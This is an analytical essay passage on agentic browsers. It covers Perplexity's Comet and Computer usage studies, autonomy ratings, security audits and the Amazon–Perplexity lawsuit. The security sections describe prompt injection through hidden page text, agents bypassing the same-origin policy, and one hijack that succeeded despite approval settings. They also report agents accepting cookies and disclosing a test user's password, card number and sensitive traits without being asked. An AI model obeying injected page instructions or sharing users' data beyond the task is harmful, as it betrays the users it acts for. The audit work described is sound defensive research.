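An experiment with planted choices would be more realistic if it used tasks people actually give their agents. The largest published record of those tasks comes from Perplexity, the maker of Comet. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analyses hundreds of millions of queries from millions of people who used Comet on desktop computers between 9 July and 22 October 2025. The lead author, Jeremy Yang, is at Harvard, and the other five authors work at Perplexity.

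### What people asked Comet to do

The researchers called a query "agentic" if Comet took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email account. Questions that Comet answered with an ordinary web search didn't count. The researchers drew a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent and classified all their agentic queries. They used a separate sample of 100,000 Comet users to compare occupations.

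Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing email, made up 36% of agentic queries. Learning and research made up 21%, media and entertainment 16%, and shopping 10%. The most common single task was helping with course exercises, at 9%. Summarising or analysing research information appeared in 7% of queries, searching for or filtering products in 6%, and summarising product information in 5%.

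The researchers created these categories by having software group a sample of queries by meaning, then merging, splitting and renaming the groups by hand. A model then gave every query one topic, one subtopic and one or more tasks. "Find a grey three-seater under $900 and put it in my cart" would have the topic "shopping", the subtopic "goods" and two tasks: searching for products and adding them to a cart. The model received a reworded description of what the user wanted and context such as the website, but not the query itself.

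The researchers checked the model against 1,000 queries that people had labelled. It agreed with them on 89% of topics and 83% of subtopics. Where it had those right, it agreed on 81% of tasks, so it got all three levels right for about two-thirds of the queries. The shares for topics and subtopics are therefore more reliable than the figures for single tasks. The people labelling the queries at first disagreed about the topic or subtopic of 370 of them.

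The people in the sample aren't typical either. Those who had access before Comet opened to everyone on 2 October were a third of its users but made two-thirds of the agentic queries, partly because they had used it for longer. The study also left out business accounts, private browsing and anyone who had refused to let Perplexity keep their data for training. That last exclusion probably removed many of the people who care most about control.

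Comet also determined automatically when to act. A classifier predicted from the query, the open page and the earlier conversation whether the user wanted an action or just an answer. In Perplexity's own tests its precision was 0.90, so about one in ten of the queries it classified as needing the agent did not need it. Some of the "agentic" queries in the data may therefore come from people who had only asked a question.

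### Gathering options and committing the user

People mostly asked Comet to find and compare things. They much less often asked it to buy or book them:

| What the query was about | Share of all agentic queries | Asked for a search | Asked for a purchase or booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 8.9% | 71.9% | Not listed, so 5% or less |
| Services | 1.0% | 54.5% | 20.2% |
| Flights and other transport | 2.7% | 93.4% | 9.5% |
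| Lodging | 1.8% | 92.9% | 5.5% |
| Restaurants | 0.4% | 73.8% | 25.0% |

The paper lists only tasks that appear in more than 5% of a subtopic's queries, and buying goods fell below that threshold. Even if it was just below 5%, purchases and bookings in these five categories would make up at most about 1.1% of all agentic queries.

These figures count requests, and Yang and colleagues do not report how many purchases the agent completed. A person who asked Comet to buy a couch may have cancelled at the last step, and one who asked only for a search may have then bought the top result by hand.

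People may have kept the important decisions for themselves, but a search also determines which options they choose from. About a fifth of the queries about goods asked Comet to add something to a cart. That saved a click for users who had named the product, but when a user had only described it, the agent chose the product and left the user to confirm it, as it did with De Leon's restaurant in Tucson.

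An example in the paper's appendix shows how much an agent can decide during a search. A user asks for a round trip from Boston to San Diego for a conference, preferring late-night direct flights and a low price. Comet looks up the conference dates and filters for direct flights, then for late departures. Finding few options, it widens the travel dates, discovers that overnight flights a day earlier are much cheaper, selects the cheapest outbound flight and presents its recommendations. Leaving a day earlier could mean paying for another hotel night, and the agent made that trade-off during what the study would count as a search. The behaviour is sensible, and the user can still refuse.

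The options also came from few places. The version of Comet in the study worked on one website at a time, which was Amazon for 43% of queries about goods and Booking.com for 55% of queries about lodging. The study doesn't show whether the user or the agent picked the site. Many shoppers would have gone to Amazon anyway, in which case the agent narrowed their options only within a shop they had already chosen.

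Agents can also commit users to things other than purchases. Requests to complete job applications made up 2.3% of agentic queries, about twice as many as all the purchases and bookings in the table. Another 1.8% were requests for Comet to delete or unsubscribe from emails, and 1.4% were requests to send social media or text messages. Most shops accept returns, but an employer won't forget a careless application just because the applicant withdraws it. Experiments on approval that use only shopping tasks would miss these cases.

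### How Perplexity estimated the time an agent saves

In February 2026, Perplexity released Computer, a more general agent that works across many applications and returns finished products such as reports and spreadsheets. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues compare Computer with Perplexity Search, the company's question-answering product, using data from 27 February to 27 May. Three of the four authors work at Perplexity, and the other is again Jeremy Yang.

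Because people tend to give an agent harder tasks than they give a search tool, the researchers looked for cases in which the same person had sent a nearly identical opening request to both products. They found 10,000 such pairs. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. According to the paper, Computer cut the time needed for the matched tasks by 87%, from 269 minutes to 36.

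The researchers estimated the time savings and did not time people doing the tasks. According to Jeremy Yang's blog post about the study, they separated the information Computer found, which Search could also find, from the other steps it carried out, which a Search user would have to do by hand. They then estimated how long an experienced person would need for each of those other steps. A language model's estimates, made from the text of the requests, gave similar results. Interviews with 25 users suggested even larger savings, but people may misremember how long a task used to take.

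The time people spend supervising Computer is also an assumption, set at 10 minutes per task. The published figures fit a simple calculation:

time saved = 1 − (agent's time + supervision) / time by hand = 1 − (26 + 10) / 269 ≈ 87%

If supervision took an hour instead, the saving would still be 68%. The researchers calculate that supervision would have to take four hours, 24 times as long as they assumed, to eliminate the saving. They also find that Computer would still save time if their estimates of manual work were several times too high. So Computer probably saves time on these tasks, though exactly how much is uncertain.

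The ten-minute assumption matters more for control than for speed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed a silent error spent almost 11 minutes on one short programming task. Ten minutes may be too little to check 26 minutes of an agent's work on a longer task. The study can't show whether users spent ten minutes, an hour or no time checking.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), an independent comparison of 48 workers with four agent systems, found that the agents were 88% to 97% faster than people but produced lower-quality work and sometimes made things up. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*, the same research found that automation could slow people down by 17.7% once they had to verify the results. Today's agents are better than those of 2025, so the quality gap has probably narrowed, but checking still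 takes time even when the result is right.

### Work that users may be unable to check

The Computer study also found that people attempted a wider range of work with the agent. PPC Land reports that 59% of their Computer queries fell outside their main occupation, compared with 50% of their Search queries. The average Computer task drew on 2.40 fields of knowledge, and the average Search task on 1.74. About 23% of Computer queries included a kind of activity that the researchers did not find in the same people's Search queries.

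The researchers inferred each person's occupation from the most common topic of their queries. Someone who asks mainly about tax and then has Computer build a website for a football club would count as working outside their occupation, even if building websites is a hobby they know well. So the nine-point difference is only rough evidence that people are taking on work they don't understand.

Yang argues that agents let people attempt tasks that are "costly to produce but relatively easy to verify". This is true of only some tasks. A person who can't program can click through a website and see that the booking form works, but not whether it stores customers' details safely. A couch buyer who has an agent write a legal complaint to the shop can check the dates and the price, but may not know whether the letter cites the right law. If Computer's users are like the beginners in Dissanayake and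 colleagues' experiment, they will have the most trouble checking the work they couldn't have done without the agent.

Users sent more follow-up requests for verification with Computer than with Search. That is a good sign, though it depends on what they asked for. Users can catch a mistake if they ask for a source and open it, but an agent that is asked whether it is sure may only repeat the mistake.

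Per-query dissatisfaction was 55% lower with Computer. The researchers judged dissatisfaction from each user's next message, for instance whether it corrected the agent or repeated the request. PPC Land points out that a user who accepts a polished but wrong result counts as satisfied.

### Pauses, stops and missing evidence

Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions, compared with 0.8% for Search. It asked for approval in 24.2% of sessions and asked the user an open question in 16.9%. The open questions may give people more control than the approvals, because people can say what they want before the agent has settled on a course of action. The blog post doesn't report how often people refused approval, and even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret, just as Anthropic's 97% approval rate for Claude Code was.

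Users stopped 3.7% of Computer sessions and 3.4% of Search sessions. Yang takes the similar rates as a sign that people largely trust Computer to finish. But Computer ran almost 50 times as long, so people had far more opportunity to stop it. The low stop rate could also mean that little went wrong, or that many people were doing something else while it ran.

Company logs don't contain the facts needed to distinguish these explanations. They record that a user accepted a hotel, but not which hotel the user would have picked alone. If an agent copies a price wrongly, the logs show no correction whether the user missed the error or fixed it by hand. They also usually end before a user comes to regret a decision. A couch may arrive three weeks later and turn out to be too deep for the room, and if the buyer returns it through the shop's website in another browser, Perplexity will have no record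 of the return.

Perplexity could find out more without reading anyone's messages. It could ask a random sample of users what they want before the agent starts, show some of them three options instead of one, and ask all of them a month later whether they would make the same choice again. The researchers warn that the Comet data don't show how far people automate their work, because users may delegate only parts of a task and do the rest elsewhere.

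People also differ in what they would have done without an agent. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) describes how one low-vision technology expert used Comet. He found it promising as an aid for navigating the web, although the study also identified limited user control as a problem. For someone who struggles to read a crowded results page, an agent that offers three hotels may widen the choice. One expert's experience can't show how common this is, but a log would record his requests in the same way as anyone else's.

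The authors' ties to Perplexity are a bigger concern for the Computer study than for the Comet study. The finding that people rarely ask Comet to buy things does little to promote it, whereas a company would want customers to hear about the other headline estimate for Computer, a 94% reduction in cost. That estimate also depends on assumptions that Perplexity's staff helped to choose.

### How Comet and ChatGPT Agent divided the work

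Documentation can show what users are able to do, but not whether they do it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025. They used public documents and, where possible, tried the products, but ran no experiments on them.

The index rated autonomy using five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), each named after the user's role. An operator directs the agent and makes the decisions. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and a consultant gives feedback when the agent asks for it. An approver only decides whether to allow certain actions, and an observer just watches. The index placed Comet at the top two levels, approver and observer, and ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI added to its chatbot in July 2025, between collaborator and approver.

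| | Comet | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 4 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Steering during a task | Hardly any opportunity | The user can take over and hand control back |
| Approval | The reviewers never met a request | Required for some actions, such as checking out |
| Stopping | At any time | At any time |
| Trace | Reasoning and actions visible | Reasoning and actions visible |
| Watch mode | None listed | Required for sensitive tasks |

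A Comet user could therefore see what the agent was doing and end the task, but had little chance to redirect it. If the agent was looking at leather couches and the buyer wanted fabric, the buyer would have to stop it and start again. ChatGPT Agent let the buyer step in, pick a filter and hand the task back, but according to the AI Agent Index's entry for *ChatGPT Agent*, it could sometimes carry on if the user didn't answer its question.

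The index's finding on whether Comet asks for users' approval is uncertain. Its entry states only that the reviewers hadn't "run into scenarios where it asks for user approval". Yet ICAI described an update, released before the index's cut-off date, that made Comet's assistant ask before logging in or completing a purchase. Perhaps the reviewers tried Comet before the update, or never gave it a task that would trigger a request. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments.

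The levels also describe a product's design rather than how people use it. A user whose role is "approver" may approve everything without reading it, and an "observer" who knows the subject may catch a mistake at once. Staufer and colleagues caution that more autonomy isn't necessarily better, and the same is true of less autonomy.

### What Perplexity has changed

The updated Comet assistant reached all users on 6 November 2025. It can work across several tabs, so it no longer has to take all its options from one site. The update also introduced permission choices for individual users. Someone who only wants an answer can now keep the agent from starting, unless they have let it act automatically, in which case the software decides whether to start. The usage study's data end two weeks before the update, so they can't show which permission choice people prefer or how often they refuse a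 purchase.

In the same month, Perplexity added Privacy Snapshot, a panel on Comet's home page. Digital Watch's *Comet browser update puts privacy in users’ hands* reports that people can use it to turn the assistant's permissions on and off. Holguin (2025), in *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls*, lists access to browsing history, open tabs and websites among these permissions. People are more likely to change a setting they can see, but the panel only controls what the assistant can access and doesn't show which options the assistant passed over.

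*Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Perplexity had begun charging for browser control through Computer credits. Paying subscribers objected. Charging per task could increase or reduce people's control. People may make more small decisions themselves, or someone shopping for a couch may accept the first one the agent finds because another search would use more credits.

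On 27 November 2026, two Californians filed a proposed class action alleging that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even after they had used a privacy setting to turn off its access to their browsing history. The plaintiffs blame two extensions that come with the browser, according to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026). The extensions allegedly send each address, along with identifiers for the device and the visitor, before the user has opened the assistant. These addresses can be revealing because they often include the words someone searched for.

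No court has tested these claims, and the complaint doesn't include Perplexity's side. If the claims are true, the setting was what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, at least for this data. The switch would look the same whether or not it worked, so the two users could not have known unless someone examined what the browser sends.

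## Security audits and the Amazon lawsuit against Perplexity

Security researchers can learn things about a browser that its users can't see. They build test websites, have an agent visit them, and record what it reads, clicks and sends. Much of this work concerns prompt injection, which means putting instructions for an agent in the text of a page.

### When a page gives the instructions

A language model receives the user's request and the page's contents together, and has to work out which words are instructions. Developers train models to treat page text only as information, but this doesn't always work. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes the contest between attackers and developers as an arms race, and notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that perfect protection within the model is impossible.

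Suppose a couch seller's page contains text meant for shopping agents, and an agent ranks that couch first because of it. The buyer gets a recommendation, perhaps with sensible remarks about width and price, and assumes the agent based it on the buyer's wishes. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the agent is tracking the seller's reasons instead. A person watching closely can sometimes spot a dark pattern, but injected text may be invisible to them. The buyer can still refuse the order, but a confirmation request describes the action without showing what led the agent to propose it.

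### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Since 1995 browsers have had a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content. It keeps an unsafe site in one tab from reading the user's bank page in another, and an advert on an email page from reading the emails. An agent may be able to read both the unsafe site and the bank's site, just as its user can. A page that takes control of the agent through prompt injection could then use it to reach the other site, so the policy protects the user only as well as the agent resists such attacks.

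Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers by hand in January and February 2026. They used their own accounts and harmless pages about a fictional Alice and the animals she likes. The table gives some of their results.

| Browser | Read content embedded from another site | Read a hidden password | Typed into a page when the user asked | Followed instructions on a page |
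|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The University of Washington announced that four of the seven browsers gave attackers ways around the same-origin policy. The researchers demonstrated data theft on only one of them, Atlas. In Claude, Gemini and Comet, they found the conditions for a similar attack but no prompt injection that worked, though they hadn't tried to develop a sophisticated one. To test whether agents would follow a page's instructions, they told each agent to do what the page instructed, which is more help than a real attacker would usually get. A "No" in the last column therefore means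 only that an agent resisted a simple test or couldn't act at all, and the agent may still be unsafe.

Some risks don't require prompt injection. When the researchers asked Comet near the end of the tests which animals Alice liked, it listed seven, drawing on earlier pages and conversations. An agent with this kind of memory could read a false claim about a shop's returns policy on one site and repeat it as fact weeks later, when the buyer has no reason to connect it with that site.

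The researchers gave all the makers more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, although the paper calls the Atlas demonstration a full proof of concept. Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. The paper also lists Perplexity as not responding, but according to the university's announcement, Perplexity declined the report.

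Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work, and Microsoft's browser was among the safer ones. The researchers published their test pages, so others can check the result. But the result is out of date, because Copilot couldn't operate web pages at the time and now can, and OpenAI has closed Atlas.

The underlying problem has persisted since those versions. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, describes a set of tests for it and again finds agents carrying information between sites that browsers are supposed to keep apart. In *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, Zahn (2026) reports later tests that hijacked five AI browsers. The attack on Claude succeeded even though the extension was set to ask for permission before acting, so users can't rely on approval requests to stop an attack.

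Roesner and Kohlbrenner don't expect warnings to solve the problem either, because earlier studies found that people often miss them and tire of frequent prompts. They would rather have browsers use a separate agent for each site, track where each piece of information came from, and let only a person take certain actions. Such limits can make an agent less useful. Firefox's assistant, the least risky of the seven, received a page's text only when the user pressed a "Summarize page" button. Their paper recommends avoiding agentic browsers for now, while their project website advises only caution.

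### Choices the user never sees

Agents can also make decisions against their users' wishes when nobody is attacking them. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) ran 15 privacy tests on eight agents. They found 30 problems that people wouldn't have faced when using the underlying browser directly, with at least two in every agent. Seven of these were cases of an agent sending page contents to a model on a company's computers, which is how most of these products work. Five of the 15 tests found no problems.

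Six of the agents, including Comet and ChatGPT Agent, gave no warning about a test page on Google's list of dangerous sites. Ukani and colleagues cite research in which most people heeded such warnings, a more hopeful result than those of the older studies on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner base their view. If people do heed the warnings, an agent that omits them removes an effective safeguard. The user may also assume that the agent has already checked that the site is genuine.

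The researchers then built a mock shoe shop and asked each agent to find the lowest price. One product page had a cookie banner with buttons to accept or reject all cookies. Four agents accepted all cookies in at least one version of the page. ChatGPT Agent did so only when the page required a choice, while one version of the agent Browser Use did so every time because its developers had included an extension that accepts cookies automatically. Google's Project Mariner told the user about the banner.

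Other versions of the page asked for personal details, which the agents had learned in an earlier chat with a fictional user called Sarah. Two agents, Browserbase's Director and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, gave the shop her email address, password, race and sexual orientation, even when the price was already visible and the form only offered a discount. Director also gave it her credit card number. Someone in Sarah's position would have received the right price and might never have learned which personal details the agent had disclosed.

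Perplexity added the missing warnings after the researchers reported the problem. Amazon paid the researchers a bounty for reporting the problem in its agent, Nova Act. OpenAI dismissed the same report. Browserbase dismissed all four reports about Director, including the one about leaked personal details.

### What Comet did on Amazon

These audits examine threats that websites could pose to users, while Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is a website operator's complaint about the user's agent.

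Comet's assistant can browse and buy inside a customer's password-protected Amazon account. According to the appeals court, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds*, 2026).

Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October that Perplexity had agreed to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms, but then sent them back without telling Amazon. Amazon sued Perplexity in November. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports the allegation that Comet identified itself to Amazon as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

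The suit relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to destroy data they had obtained there (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

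On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Its central reasoning, quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), was that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon, through their own computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent. But they wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for harm its assistant caused.

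Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had just blocked another shopping agent, Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it.

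### Whose permission counts

Perplexity argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. On this view, a couch buyer who may shop on Amazon may also choose the software she shops with, just as she may use a password manager or a screen reader. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), the browser maker Mozilla and others supported Perplexity's appeal. There is also a commercial reason to be wary of letting a shop exclude agents, since it can then keep customers looking at its own rankings and adverts. The Ninth Circuit wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

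Amazon replies that a customer can't let someone else into a shop on the owner's behalf. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its request for a rehearing, summarised by MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents. The security audits give this argument some support, because if a hostile page takes control of an agent inside a customer's account, the shop may have to deal with the unwanted order. But Amazon's commercial interests are as clear as Perplexity's. It complains that agents bypass its personalised pages, but Amazon also uses those pages to choose what customers see.

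Both sides reason by analogy, and the analogies support different conclusions. At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers (Stockopedia). Staufer and colleagues note that, outside this case, Perplexity has justified ignoring files that set out where automated visitors may go by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". But a shop can turn away a human assistant, whoever sent them, and Perplexity did better in court when its assistant was treated as a tool.

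The tool analogy is weakest when the agent follows a stranger's instructions. A buyer who sends Comet to Amazon for a couch is plausibly the one visiting Amazon. If text on another site makes the agent open her order history, it is much less natural to say that she opened it. The appeal didn't depend on a case like that.

### Who answers for the steps in between

Winning the right to use an agent may leave users with more responsibility, because customers who are treated as the ones accessing Amazon may also be responsible for breaking its rules. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In September, Muse's users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could bring claims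 against users.

If the buyer tells an agent to order a grey three-seat couch for under $900, she has clearly authorised it to open the shop and put a couch in the cart. If the agent also accepts tracking cookies, it does so without asking her, and she might have agreed or refused. If hidden text on a page makes it send her address to another site, she has not authorised that. These steps are all part of one approved task, so a log that records only her click on "Start" would show the same consent for each.

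The user can hardly be responsible for the last act under the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility, because she had no way of knowing about it. The agent's maker knows more about its weaknesses and decides what the agent can read, which is a good reason to hold the maker responsible for acts that the user neither requested nor could have foreseen. Responsibility is easier to share when the user has ignored a clear warning or chosen to let the agent act without asking. But a maker that was held responsible for every step might protect itself by asking the user to approve each one, which would encourage approval fatigue.

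Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what the software company does to help, and to treat the company as the legal actor once its help crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. Comet's dependence on instructions from Perplexity's servers might matter in deciding whether Perplexity has crossed it. The Ninth Circuit knew about those instructions and still attributed the access to the user, but it was interpreting only the two anti-hacking laws.

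### From test pages to ordinary use

The auditors tested agents using invented people and pages built to expose weaknesses. They showed that agents can leak a password or cross from one site to another, but they didn't measure how often this happens to real users. An agent that fails on a test page may rarely meet a similar page in ordinary use, and one that passes may still fail against a more determined attacker. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to examine a large sample of ordinary sessions, including the text of each page the agent read, and check whether the agent did anything its user hadn't asked for.

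The court had even less reason to ask how much control users had, since it only had to decide who accessed Amazon's computers. Under the ruling, a customer accesses Amazon whether she compares forty couches herself and sends Comet to order her favourite or accepts the first couch Comet finds.
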